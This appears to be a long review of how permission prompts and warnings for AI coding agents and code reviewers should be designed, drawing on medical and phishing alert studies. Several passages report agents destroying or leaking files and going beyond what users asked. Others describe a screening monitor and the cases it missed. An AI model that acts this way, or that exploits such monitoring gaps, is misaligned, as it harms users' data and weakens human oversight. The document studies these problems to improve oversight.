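In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate.

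The interviews contain signs of all three causes. One participant worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests, which could be habituation or a reasonable lesson from experience. The same person said there were too many requests to go through. Another described skipping review when work was due in three hours.

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, but Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw. Real consequences may make people more careful, or people may overestimate how careful they are. Salerno and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they relied on what people reported.

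Someone who clicks "allow" 50 times may be tired or in a hurry. If a tool that learns from past approvals treated those clicks as a preference, it would turn a lapse of attention into a permanent rule.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents destroying, corrupting or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. The user's review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt hadn't given them enough information. Six involved both.

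In most of these 105 cases, users had no prompt to ignore. The researchers describe users turning prompts off to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session. The reports can't show how risky that choice is, because nobody counted the sessions in which it did no harm or the accidents that prompts prevented.

Closer attention would not have solved the problem of uninformative prompts either. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run, and the prompt doesn't show what that code does.

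### Batching, fewer prompts and automatic screening

Batching replaces many small decisions with one larger one. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user reviews the combined result and decides whether to keep it. The user sees the changed files rather than a series of commands. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. In another 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed on hold, so the user could still reject them.

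Batching works only for actions that can be undone. Reading a password can't be, so Zhong and colleagues still require permission before an agent opens sensitive files. Waiting until the end to review also gives early mistakes time to spread. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps rather than only the final result. A very large batch can also overload the user again, with hundreds of changes to read at once.

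Another option is to show fewer alerts. Ancker and colleagues suggest removing repeated alerts for the same patient, which seems sensible if the clinician has already considered them. They also cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it removed irrelevant alerts. That doesn't prove the pharmacists paid more attention to the remaining alerts, because removing alerts that people nearly always override lowers the overall rate even if their behavior doesn't change.

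Removing a prompt also removes a chance to catch a mistake. If longer sessions did cause the testers' success rate to fall from 17% to 5%, asking less often could restore the higher rate, but only for the prompts that remained. Testers would then catch more dangerous commands overall as long as the removed prompts covered less than about 70% of the dangerous commands.

Choosing which prompts to remove is difficult. In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) found that turning off drug interaction alerts across a whole hospital was problematic, because doctors' knowledge and departments' monitoring of patients varied. Letting users write their own rules has problems too. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that users wrote in advance blocked fewer excessive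 actions than either individual approval or automatic review. People had set most of the rules to "ask", and then approved most of the excessive actions when asked.

Automatic screening can check every action without tiring. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version in which a fast filter flagged suspicious actions and a model then reasoned about them. The screening model saw the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent couldn't persuade it to approve an action. When an action was blocked, the agent looked for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system stopped and asked the user.

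This version blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. When the model missed one, it had usually recognised that the action was risky but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, it might treat a request to "clean up" some code as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic acknowledged that someone who already checked every action carefully might be worse off with the screening.

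Screening could also give people more reason to read the remaining prompts. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. With these error rates, screening would flag about five actions in every 1,000, and about one in six of the flagged actions would be dangerous. A person asked about only those five would have much better reason to read each prompt than someone asked about all 1,000.

Screening may lead people to stop watching for the dangerous actions it allows, just as mammogram readers missed more of the cancers that an AI had left unmarked. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. To follow that advice, a developer has to recognise that a change is high-stakes before the agent makes it.

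## Where a warning appears: collapsed, marginal, inline or interrupting

Showing people fewer warnings helps only if they see the ones that remain, which depends partly on where the warnings appear. An AI reviewer could put the same sentence about the broken login under the faulty line, in a banner at the top of the page, behind a small arrow, or in a box that blocks approval until the colleague answers it. These formats differ mainly in what a person has to do to see the text.

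| Format | What a person does to see the text | Example in code review |
|---|---|---|
| Inline | Keeps reading the work | A comment directly under the faulty line |
| Margin or banner | Looks away from the work | A notice at the top of the pull request |
| Collapsed | Clicks a heading | "1 finding", with an arrow beside it |
| On request | Thinks of asking | A button that runs the AI reviewer |
| Interruptive | Responds before continuing | A box that opens when the colleague presses "approve" |

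Only an interrupting warning stops the task. Collapsed, marginal and inline warnings are passive, so a person can approve a change without reading them. Many tools mix formats. Anthropic's AI reviewer, for instance, shows each finding inline but collapses the reasoning behind it.

Some people who need a warning will never see it if it takes effort to open, but a warning that is hard to avoid makes people lose time when they would have been right to skip it. Most experiments have measured either missed warnings or lost time, but not both.

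### Meta's collapsed fixes

Meta has tested collapsed AI output in code review on a large scale. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that reads a human reviewer's comment and writes a code change to address it, which the code's author can accept. Meta ran two randomised trials in late 2024 to find out whether these fixes slowed reviews down. Each trial compared reviews with fixes written by OpenAI's GPT-4o to reviews without fixes.

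In the first trial, reviewers saw a preview of the fix below their own comment. In the second, the tool still showed the fix to authors but collapsed it for reviewers, who could open it.

| | Fix shown to reviewers | Fix collapsed for reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in time reviewers spent viewing the change | 6.7% | 1.24% |
| Increase in time the change spent in review, including waiting | 5.5% | 0.42% |
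| Increase in total time from publication to closing | 3.0% | 0.26% |
| Share of actionable comments where the author applied the AI's fix | 10.71% | 10.53% |

The increases in viewing time and time in review were statistically significant in the first trial, but none of the increases was significant in the second. (The paper's text gives 5.5% for viewing time as well, but its results table gives 6.7%.) Reviewers told the company they felt they had to read and check every AI fix before accepting a change. Reviews also took longer when the tool showed more fixes, even if reviewers only looked at them.

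Maddila and colleagues concluded that collapsing the fixes had solved the problem. It probably helped, but the second trial was too imprecise to confirm their conclusion. Its reported p-value implies that the true change in viewing time could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 7%, a range that includes the first trial's result. The company also ran the trials one after the other, rather than randomly assigning reviewers to see fixes open or collapsed.

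The paper doesn't report how often reviewers opened the collapsed fixes, or whether reviewers caught more or fewer defects in either trial. The first trial only partly tested open display, because the tool shortened longer fixes and people had to click to see the rest.

These were also fixes, not warnings. Each fix appeared after the reviewer had found the problem and commented on it. A reviewer who left the fix collapsed lost little, because the job of checking it fell to the author, who would see both it and the comment. But a collapsed warning about the login line may be the only sign that anything is wrong, and if the tool collapses it for everyone, possibly nobody will read it.

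Reviewers at Meta spent the extra viewing time on fixes that authors could check themselves, but taking 6.7% longer on a review would be worthwhile if the reviewer used that time to read a correct warning about authentication.

Whether to collapse warnings depends largely on how well people choose which ones to open. In the earlier example, checking all 116 warnings takes 19 hours and finds 18 serious defects. Opening 29 at random takes about five hours and finds four or five. If the headings help a team choose 29 that include three-quarters of the defects, the team finds 13 or 14 in the same time.

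### Warnings that people have to request

An on-request warning appears only when the reader asks for it, with no heading to prompt a click. Tamblyn, Huang and colleagues (2008), in *A Randomized Trial of the Effectiveness of On-demand versus Computer-triggered Drug Decision Support*, tested this format with 28 family doctors in Montreal who wrote prescriptions on handheld computers. The software checked for problems such as drug interactions, allergies and excessive doses. Half the doctors received alerts automatically, and the other half had to select "drug review" to see them. Doctors in both groups could choose how serious a problem had to be for the software to show it.

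| | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the doctors' prescriptions | 4,445 | 6,505 |
| Hidden by the doctor's chosen setting | 2,524 | 4,402 |
| Unseen because the doctor didn't use the system | 1,320 | 1,435 |
| Remaining problems that the doctor could have seen | 601 | 668 |
| Problems the doctor saw | 41 | 668 |
| Problems that led the doctor to change the prescription | 31 | 81 |

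Doctors in the on-request group saw 0.9% of all the problems, compared with 10.3% in the automatic group. Both figures are low mainly because settings and disuse hid nearly nine in ten problems in both groups. The fourth row, calculated from the paper's counts, leaves those out. Doctors with automatic alerts saw all the remaining problems, while doctors who had to ask saw about 7%.

However, doctors changed the prescription for 76% of the problems they saw on request and only 12% of those they saw automatically. The on-request system still led to changes for just 5% of the problems it could have shown, compared with 12% for automatic alerts. A hospital that tracked only response rates would wrongly conclude that the on-request system worked far better. Doctors presumably asked for a review when they already suspected something, whereas a safety check is most useful for problems that nobody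 suspects. Tamblyn and colleagues cite evidence that even doctors who are confident in their ability to spot relevant drug problems correctly identify only about half of them.

The two groups were not well matched. In the year before the trial, doctors in the on-request group had written electronic prescriptions about half as often as those in the automatic group, so they may have been less interested in the system. Automatic display had limited benefits. Doctors were no more likely to act on alerts about drugs the patient should never take than on milder ones. By the end of the trial, the automatic group had fewer cases of duplicate treatment, but the groups did not differ in how common prescribing problems were overall.

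*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) offers the closest comparison for AI code review, though it measured preferences. Ten developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar each reviewed two pull requests, one where an AI assistant presented its review at the start and one where it answered only when the developer asked a question. Developers generally preferred having the review at the start, especially for large or unfamiliar changes, but some favoured asking when they knew the code well.

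One developer worried that starting from the AI's suggestions would draw attention away from other problems, which is the narrowing of search that Tufano and colleagues observed. The same developer suggested looking for issues alone first and then asking the assistant for any more. That could preserve the person's own search, provided they remember to ask. Developers preferred to ask for help when they knew the code, but people who know the code well may be the least likely to think they need help. Aðalsteinsson and colleagues didn't count the defects that developers caught in either format.

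### Banners, toolbars and the suspicious link

Research on phishing suggests that many people don't look at a banner or margin note, even when it is already on the screen. Wu, Miller and Garfinkel (2006) tested three browser toolbars designed to expose fraudulent websites, along with other browser security indicators, and found them all ineffective. Many people didn't look at the toolbar, although the researchers had asked them to pay attention to it. Others saw its warning but disregarded it or explained it away because the web page looked legitimate. Moving the warning would help people who didn't look at it more than those who saw it and dismissed it.

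*You've Been Warned* (Egelman, Cranor and Hong, 2008) compared passive and interruptive phishing warnings. The researchers told 60 people they were in a study of online shopping. Participants used their own credit cards to buy cheap items from Amazon and eBay, then checked their email for confirmation. The researchers had sent them fake messages saying the order would be cancelled or delayed unless they followed a link. Depending on the browser, the link led to an interruptive warning, a passive one or no warning.

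| Warning | People who followed a link | People who then entered personal details |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptive, Firefox | 20 | 0 |
| Interruptive, Internet Explorer | 19 | 9 |
| Passive, Internet Explorer | 10 | 9 |
| None | 9 | 9 |

The paper reports that 79% of people heeded the interruptive warnings (the counts in the table give 77%), while only one of the ten people in the passive group heeded theirs. The passive warning worked no better than no warning.

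This is strong evidence against that particular warning, but weaker evidence against passive warnings in general. The warning was a small dialog box that could take five seconds to appear and vanished if the person was typing, so six of the ten people missed it at least once. Eight saw it on at least one site, but seven of them still entered their details. It offered no recommendation and no choice except to close it, so people who noticed it often didn't know what to do. A clear sentence beside the password box might have worked much better.

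The two interruptive warnings also had very different results. Nobody who saw Firefox's warning entered their details, but nearly half of those who saw Internet Explorer's did, a gap about as large as the one between Internet Explorer's interruptive and passive warnings. Half of the interruptive Internet Explorer group said they recognised the warning, which resembled a common message about website certificates, and some said they always ignored such messages. Egelman and colleagues grouped people by the browser they already used, so differences between the users may explain part of the gap. Still, interrupting people wasn't enough if the warning looked like one they were used to dismissing.

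Some people were protected without reading anything, because closing the warning window happened to be the safe choice. Two closed the Internet Explorer warning, went back to the email and tried the link again four or five times, believing the websites were broken. An AI reviewer's warning could protect people in the same way if the easiest way to dismiss it left the change unapproved.

A warning can also appear where a person is about to make the mistake. Petelka, Zou and Schaub (2019), in *Put Your Warning Where Your Link Is*, studied this approach in email. Phishing messages often disguise a link's real destination, and email programs do little to help people check it. According to *Anti-Phishing Warnings in Email Inboxes*, Petelka's summary of the work, warnings near the suspicious link were more effective than either banners in the email's header or full-screen browser warnings that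 appeared after the person had clicked.

The advantage over full-screen warnings is surprising if interruption matters most, but timing may explain it. People see a full-screen warning after they have decided a link is worth following and clicked it. They see a warning beside the link before they decide, while they are looking at the link. But the researchers didn't test warnings on harmless links, so their results don't show how many legitimate links people would avoid.

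In code review, a comment under the faulty line corresponds to a warning beside the link, and a summary at the top of the pull request corresponds to the header banner. The phishing results favour the comment, though Sun and colleagues' data on line-level and whole-file tools can't separate the effect of a comment's position from that of its quality. Reviewers also approve the change as a whole, often with a button far from the faulty line. They may therefore make the mistake at the approval button, and a short reminder there of unresolved serious findings could reach a reviewer who never scrolled to the line.

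### When a warning stops the task

Many people heed warnings that interrupt them. *Alice in Warningland*, a field study, recorded more than 25 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about phishing and malicious software, a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's warnings about website certificates. If most of the certificate warnings were false alarms, as Herley believed, many people who turned back gained nothing by it.

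Warnings that interrupt people can also fail. In *Why Phishing Works* (2006), 15 of 22 participants clicked past pop-up warnings about fraudulent certificates without hesitating. A pop-up requires a response before people can continue, but they can click a button without reading the text.

Medicine has the most trials of interruptive warnings. Bell and colleagues' review included 12 randomised trials of interruptive prescribing alerts, eight of which found that prescribing improved. It included no randomised trials of passive alerts. All four studies that tested only passive alerts found an improvement, but they compared prescribing before and after the alerts or followed it over time, so other changes could have contributed.

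The review doesn't establish that interruptive alerts work better than passive ones, because researchers have rarely tested passive ones. Among the non-randomised studies, 38 of 43 interruptive systems improved prescribing, which is no better than the passive systems' four out of four. One of the passive systems, for adjusting drug doses in patients with poor kidney function, was also among the few alerts of either kind that researchers linked to better health, in this case less kidney damage. Even when a trial shows that an interruptive alert works better than no alert, it doesn't show that the interruption was necessary.

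In *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, Chen, Cutrona and colleagues (2023) used records from seven cancer clinics to study an alert that reminded staff to ask patients about smoking. The alert popped up when someone opened the patient's chart, and it also appeared without interrupting in a general section of the record. Staff marked the task as complete in 2,817 visits, using the pop-up 84.7% of the time and the passive version 15.4% of the time.

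The researchers concluded that staff were much more responsive to the pop-up than to the passive reminder. But those percentages are shares of completed tasks, not response rates for each version. The pop-up appeared as soon as the chart opened, so staff who would have answered the passive reminder later may have dealt with the pop-up first. Without the pop-up, the passive reminder would probably have accounted for more than 15% of the original total of completed tasks, but the data can't show how much more.

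Staff clicked to acknowledge the screening as complete in 55% of the visits where the alert appeared, but the answers were in the patient's record in only 32%. Chen and colleagues found that some clinics had specialist helpers to record the answers, and staff there were likely to bypass the screening and still mark it as done. For an AI reviewer, the equivalent would be a colleague clicking "I've checked this" because they believe the author will do the checking.

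Staff responded to the same interrupting box far more often when it suited the visit. They marked the task as complete in 63.1% of visits where physicians considered smoking questions a normal part of care, such as a first consultation, but in only 3.5% of less relevant visits, such as laboratory appointments. A warning about a code change may also get few responses if it appears while the colleague is reading someone else's work.

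### The cost in time and irritation

Dismissing an interruptive warning doesn't necessarily save time. In the cancer clinics, staff spent an average of 53 seconds per visit when they completed the smoking alert and 52 seconds when they postponed it. For a second alert, about offering help to quit, completing took 50 seconds and postponing took 67. One reason is that postponed alerts returned after ten minutes or when someone reopened the chart. The smoking alert appeared 2.7 times for every time staff completed it, and 12.7 times in one clinic.

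*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) cites a large hospital system where interruptive alerts appeared 53,106 times a month and took up about 71 hours of staff time. The average was less than five seconds per alert, which is long enough to close it but seldom long enough to think about its content. For a large organisation, 71 hours a month is little staff time, so habituation may be the bigger problem.

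Khan and Schnipper interviewed 22 people at a Boston hospital, 15 of them clinicians who received the alerts. The clinicians were willing to stop for serious safety risks but resented stopping for minor ones. One said they might click through an alert when moving quickly between patients and entering orders. Others wanted flags that kept the information visible without interrupting their work, or batches of alerts they could deal with when they had a spare minute. One suggested the afternoon, when clinicians write their notes.

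By contrast, one of the people who approve the alerts feared that without an interruption someone would miss a task and cause a safety incident or a citation from the hospital's accreditor. An information systems manager considered a 20% acceptance rate good, though at that rate clinicians get four unwanted interruptions for each useful one. The interviews may overstate clinicians' irritation, because only four of the roughly 444 first invited agreed to take part, and those with strong complaints had more reason to reply.

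An interruption is more disruptive when it pulls someone away from a different task. One developer in the WirelessCar study estimated that switching tasks for even three minutes loses 20 minutes of work. A chat message about a finding could have that effect if it arrives while the colleague is writing code. A box on the review page should disrupt them much less, because they see it while they are already thinking about the change.

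### Choosing a format for each finding

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned the same AI reviewer's warnings to inline, marginal, collapsed and interrupting formats and counted the defects people caught. Meta tested fixes, and the WirelessCar study recorded preferences. The case for any particular format in AI code review therefore rests on evidence from browsers, email and hospitals, where warnings are usually shorter and the work is different.

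A medical trial provides a model for a direct test. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested alerts for a single hazard, prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with certain painkillers. One group received an alert that required a response, and the control group received a commercial passive alert. A software company could run a similar trial with, say, findings about authentication. It would need to count the defects that reached users as well as the clicks, and run the test long enough to see whether the response faded.

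Until someone does this, inline comments are a sensible default for findings about a specific line, because the colleague is already reading there and can compare the claim with the code. A banner works better for problems with no single location, such as a missing test or two files that contradict each other. Since people overlook banners, a serious finding shouldn't appear only in one.

Collapsed text suits supporting detail and minor suggestions, as long as the visible heading states the problem. A colleague can judge whether to open a finding headed "Expired passwords are accepted", but has almost no basis for judging one headed "1 issue found". Output shown only on request is useful for explanations and second opinions, but it is a poor way to catch problems that nobody suspects, as the Montreal doctors' experience shows.

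Interruption is worth its cost for findings that are serious and reasonably likely to be right. A simple estimate compares the time it takes with the extra losses it prevents. An interruption pays when

(extra share of warnings acted on) × PPV × L > cost of the interruption

Suppose people deal with 60% of the real problems described in inline comments, and a box at the approval button would raise that to 95%. If 15.5% of warnings are right (the PPV) and each interruption takes one minute, the box saves time on average when a real problem left alone would waste more than about 18 minutes. The box is therefore clearly worth showing for a broken login, but not for most naming problems.

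The estimate favors interruption too much because it assumes that each box has no effect on the next. If a team interrupted people for every finding above the 18-minute mark, the box might soon fall short of 95%. The team would do better to set a much higher threshold and show the box just before approval, when the colleague can still act on the problem.

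## Required acknowledgement, reasons and delays

The colleague may dismiss a warning unread even if it appears in a box just before approval. Some designs therefore require the colleague to click "OK", wait ten seconds for the approval button to become active, write a reason, or get a security engineer's agreement before merging.

| What the person must do | What this can force | What it can't force |
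|---|---|---|
| Click to acknowledge | A pause in the task | Reading |
| Wait before continuing | Time with the warning on the screen | Looking at it |
| Select or retype part of the warning | Looking at those words | Understanding them or judging them correctly |
| Give a reason | An answer of some kind | A true or considered answer |
| Give a reason that colleagues will see | An answer with the person's name on it | A correct decision |
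| Get past a hard stop, for example by calling an expert | A halt to the risky action | A halt only when the warning is right |

### What a click shows

People often accept a dialog box because they recognise its type. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed 12 versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a version resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. Polite wording and buttons that presented the choice as voluntary made people less likely to consent. Böhme and Köpsell concluded that years of compulsory licence agreements had taught people to accept such dialogs blindly. Clicks alone couldn't show who had read the terms, so they also used response times and visits to the help page as signs of thought.

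An extra click also did little when people were dismissing a warning rather than agreeing to terms. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues paid people to review three online games. The third game supposedly needed Microsoft's Silverlight software, and 2,277 people reached what looked like a Windows installation box. The box named the publisher as Microsoft for some people and "Miicr0s0ft" for others. One version added a pop-up that asked people to look at the publisher's name and click "OK". In the pop-up group, 55% of people installed the software from the false publisher, compared with 61% of those who saw the ordinary box. Afterwards, 66% in the pop-up group couldn't correctly identify the publisher, compared with 63% in the ordinary group.

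Acknowledgements that people can skip have the opposite problem, because a missing one doesn't prove that the person missed the warning. Harrison, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of methods of alert acknowledgement by critical care clinicians*, asked 12 intensive care clinicians to send an email acknowledging every severe sepsis alert. The clinicians acknowledged 3% of the alerts that appeared as an icon in the patient record system and 51% of simulated alerts sent to their pagers. They probably overlooked many of the icons, but they may have seen some and treated the patient without sending the email.

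### Waiting, swiping and retyping

Other versions of the installation box kept the "install" option disabled until the person had waited or done something with the publisher's name. In one, a yellow highlight spread to the name and the option stayed disabled for five seconds. In another, people had to swipe the mouse pointer across the name, and in a third they had to retype it. The percentages below come from the paper's counts, and each figure in the first two columns is based on roughly 85 to 110 people.

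| Version of the box | Installed from Microsoft | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" and couldn't identify it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63% | 61% | 51% |
| Extra pop-up with an "OK" button | 68% | 55% | 46% |
| Name in yellow on black, no delay | 65% | 39% | 32% |
| Highlight and five-second wait | 60% | 31% | 15% |
| Swipe across the name | 56% | 36% | 26% |
| Retype the name | 60% | 32% | 8% |

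People who saw the ordinary box installed the false software about as often as the real software, so the publisher's name hardly affected their decision. Most designs that forced a wait or an action made a clear difference, though the result for swiping alone wasn't statistically significant.

About a third of people still installed the false software after retyping the name. Of those 31 people, 23 could later pick "Miicr0s0ft" from a list, so they had noticed the odd spelling and gone ahead. In earlier pilot tests, people who did this often said their antivirus software made them feel safe. The other eight couldn't identify the name they had just typed. Retyping a warning about the login service would make the colleague look at the words, but it wouldn't teach them how the login code works.

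Longer waits can also put people off things they have good reason to do. In a second, smaller experiment, a game asked for access to the person's computer. Increasing the wait from five to ten seconds reduced the share who granted access to all their files from 27% to 19%, and the share who granted a harmless request from 36% to 24%. These figures are rough because each group had fewer than 40 people, but there is no sign that the extra five seconds helped people tell the two requests apart.

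In Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' third experiment, described earlier, the text of a box changed after people had dismissed it many times, and the new text told them to press "No" to finish early. When the box had no forced wait or action, at most a fifth of people followed the new instruction the first time it appeared, even when the text was yellow on black, which had done well when people saw it only once. With a forced wait or action, between 44% and 74% followed it, and retyping had the highest rate. The researchers acknowledged that people annoyed by these designs may have been keener to try "No" as soon as it became available.

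That experiment compared designs only after heavy repetition, so it couldn't show how much repetition had weakened each one. In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues added groups who saw the box only a few times before the text changed. With the plain box, repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change by about two-thirds, but it had no such effect with the two designs that made people interact with the text. In *Replication* (2019), Busse, Fahl and colleagues repeated the test with the plain box and the swipe design.

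| Boxes seen before the text changed | Plain box, 2014 | Swipe, 2014 | Plain box, 2019 | Swipe, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 58% | 28% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 58% | 22% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 55% | 15% | 37% |

In the replication, the share of people who responded correctly after swiping fell from 55% to 37%. Swiping still did more than twice as well as the plain box after 20 repetitions, but the claim that it resists habituation now looks too strong. Seeing 20 boxes in a few minutes is also a poor model of using a tool for years.

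Practice cut the median response time from 37 seconds on the first attempt to less than five by the end of the repetitions, including three or four for the swipe itself. That is a short delay for an occasional warning about authentication. But the designer must know in advance which words matter. In the installation box, only the publisher's name could reveal the fraud, while the important part of a code review finding may be its reasoning or a line in another file.

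Busse and colleagues also found that people paid more attention when they had something to lose. In a separate experiment with 1,236 people, some earned a small bonus for each safe message they opened and lost all of it if they opened one from an unknown sender. The share of choices in which they ignored a warning was 12 to 14 percentage points lower than among people with no bonus, without any added step in the warning box. This fits the earlier argument that colleagues have less reason to check warnings when someone else bears the loss.

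### What stated reasons reveal

Designers can learn more from the reasons people give for dismissing a warning than from clicks alone. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied an alert for primary care doctors whose patients had kidney disease and high blood pressure. It appeared when the doctor opened the patient's chart, with orders for a drug and a blood test already ticked. A doctor who didn't want to accept the orders had to choose a reason from a list or click "remind me next visit", which required no reason.

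Doctors overrode 59.6% of the 1,243 alerts and postponed another 14.6%. In 650 of the 742 overrides, the reason they chose was that they would repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. The researchers took this as a sign that the doctors had read and understood the recommendation. This is weak evidence, because "will review chart" is a believable answer to almost any alert, and a doctor could choose it without reading the alert. Choosing it also doesn't prove that the doctor later reviewed the chart.

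The 98 comments that doctors typed were more useful. Some doctors wrote that the patient had reacted badly to the recommended drug, information that the alert's rules had missed. Others wrote that a specialist was managing the patient's blood pressure, so the alert had reached the wrong person. One doctor had never met the patient, and another asked the designers to remove an alert "that stops me from starting a visit". These complaints suggest different fixes, which designers couldn't identify from the 59.6% override rate alone. By collecting similar comments, designers of an AI reviewer could learn whether colleagues dismiss findings because the findings are wrong, because someone else owns the code or because the box opens too early.

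One doctor's whole comment was "x", and doctors at the Alabama hospital described earlier admitted choosing meaningless reasons to get past allergy alerts. Nobody seems to have measured how common this is. A list of preset reasons makes it harder to measure, because a doctor who always picks the first option looks conscientious, while one who types "x" is visibly not engaging.

Override reasons can also make a useful alert look ineffective. In the randomised trial of this alert, 49.9% of patients whose doctors received it got care in line with its recommendations, compared with 34.6% of patients whose doctors didn't. Blood pressure also improved more in the alert group. Many doctors evidently dismissed the alert and then ordered the treatment in their own way.

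The pre-ticked orders may have caused some commission errors. In four cases a doctor seems to have prescribed a drug by mistake, which was discovered because the patient got in touch. One patient had found a blood pressure drug on their list that they had never taken. An AI reviewer that preselects "apply fix" would carry a similar risk, since accepting the fix would be the quickest way to close the box.

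### Reasons that colleagues can read

People may think harder about a reason if others will see it. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for coughs and colds that antibiotics can't cure, and US researchers tried to discourage this with what they called accountable justification. *How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours of healthcare workers?* describes the version in their pilot trial. When a doctor ordered an antibiotic for a respiratory infection, an alert summarised the guidelines and asked for a written justification, which would go into the patient's record for other clinicians to read. If the doctor left the box blank, the record would state that they had given no justification. Doctors who cancelled the prescription didn't have to write anything.

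*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell and colleagues, 2016) reports that in the pilot, prescribing for infections that don't call for antibiotics fell from 24.7% of visits to 5.2% in a year. The fall was not significantly linked to the justifications or to the trial's other two measures, which were suggesting alternative treatments and comparing doctors with their peers. All the doctors had also taken a short course on the guidelines beforehand, and they may have prescribed more carefully because they knew researchers were watching. A clinic that introduced the alert without a comparison group could easily have credited it with the whole fall.

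Meeker and colleagues tested the same measures in a larger trial published in 2016 and this time found an effect. According to *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, inappropriate prescribing fell by 7.0 percentage points more than in the comparison group (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1).

This is good evidence that such prompts can change decisions, but it doesn't show that accountability was the reason. An accountable justification alert interrupts the doctor, repeats the guidelines, makes prescribing more work than cancelling, and exposes the doctor's reasoning to colleagues. Any of these could reduce prescribing. To isolate accountability, researchers would need to give some doctors the same alert and text box but keep their answers private.

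Research on security dialogs comes closer to making this separation. In *Improving security decisions with polymorphic and audited dialogs*, Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón (2007) tested dialogs that forced people to pay attention by repeatedly changing the form of the required answer and delaying their responses. They also tested dialogs that told people others would receive their answers. In a later paper, Villamarín-Salomón and Brustoloni (2010) noted that the changing dialogs made responses significantly more thoughtful, and that responses improved further when auditors penalised unreasonable ones. Accountability therefore seems to improve responses beyond the effect of attention alone, although the penalties may have mattered more than knowing that others would see the answers. Busse and colleagues doubted that many organisations could use this method, because someone has to do the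 auditing.

Accountability could also backfire with an unreliable AI reviewer. Complying with the antibiotic alert was easier than overriding it, which makes sense when compliance is nearly always right. If only 15.5% of an AI reviewer's warnings point to a serious defect, as in the earlier example, the same design would encourage colleagues to change working code to avoid explaining themselves. Requiring a short public reason for either accepting or rejecting a finding would remove that bias, but colleagues would have to write more.

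### When the system refuses

Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes (2018), in *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, distinguish hard stops from soft stops, which usually need only an acknowledgement. Someone can get past a hard stop only by taking a significant further step, such as consulting a pharmacist, so it doesn't depend on them reading the warning or agreeing with it. The designers of the kidney disease alert called it a hard stop, but it wasn't one by this definition because a doctor could close it with a click or two.

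Brian Strom and his colleagues tested a nearly hard stop at two Philadelphia hospitals in 2006 and 2007. It was meant to keep clinicians from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic combination that makes warfarin much more likely to cause bleeding. As Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, the software blocked an order for either drug if the patient was already taking the other. The clinician could override the block by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was needed to prevent a particular type of pneumonia.

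The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians, nearly all of them junior doctors, either to this alert or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned them about the risk. They counted a response as successful if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. 57% of the 194 alerts succeeded, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions when a clinician in the control group would have triggered one. The alert worked best in the first three months and became steadily less effective after that, but it still worked better than usual practice at the end.

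Four patients in the alert group went without treatment they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient didn't receive it preventively. The other two waited one and three days for warfarin. The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the ethics board considered the delays serious enough to end the trial early. The board had been so confident the alert would work that it initially questioned whether denying it to the control group was ethical.

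Strom and Schinnar thought it unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms. The alerts involved 52 patients, so roughly one in 13 had treatment delayed or missed. Clinicians also dropped about 85 more orders than they would have at the control group's rate, but some of the alerts were repeats for the same patient, and the researchers didn't know how many bleeds were prevented by dropping the orders. The ten-minute measure also counts a dropped order as a success even if the patient needed the drug. The researchers found the harm only because they checked for it every month. Many studies don't look for effects on patients. Ten of the 13 randomised trials of prescribing alerts that Bell and colleagues reviewed reported no patient outcomes.

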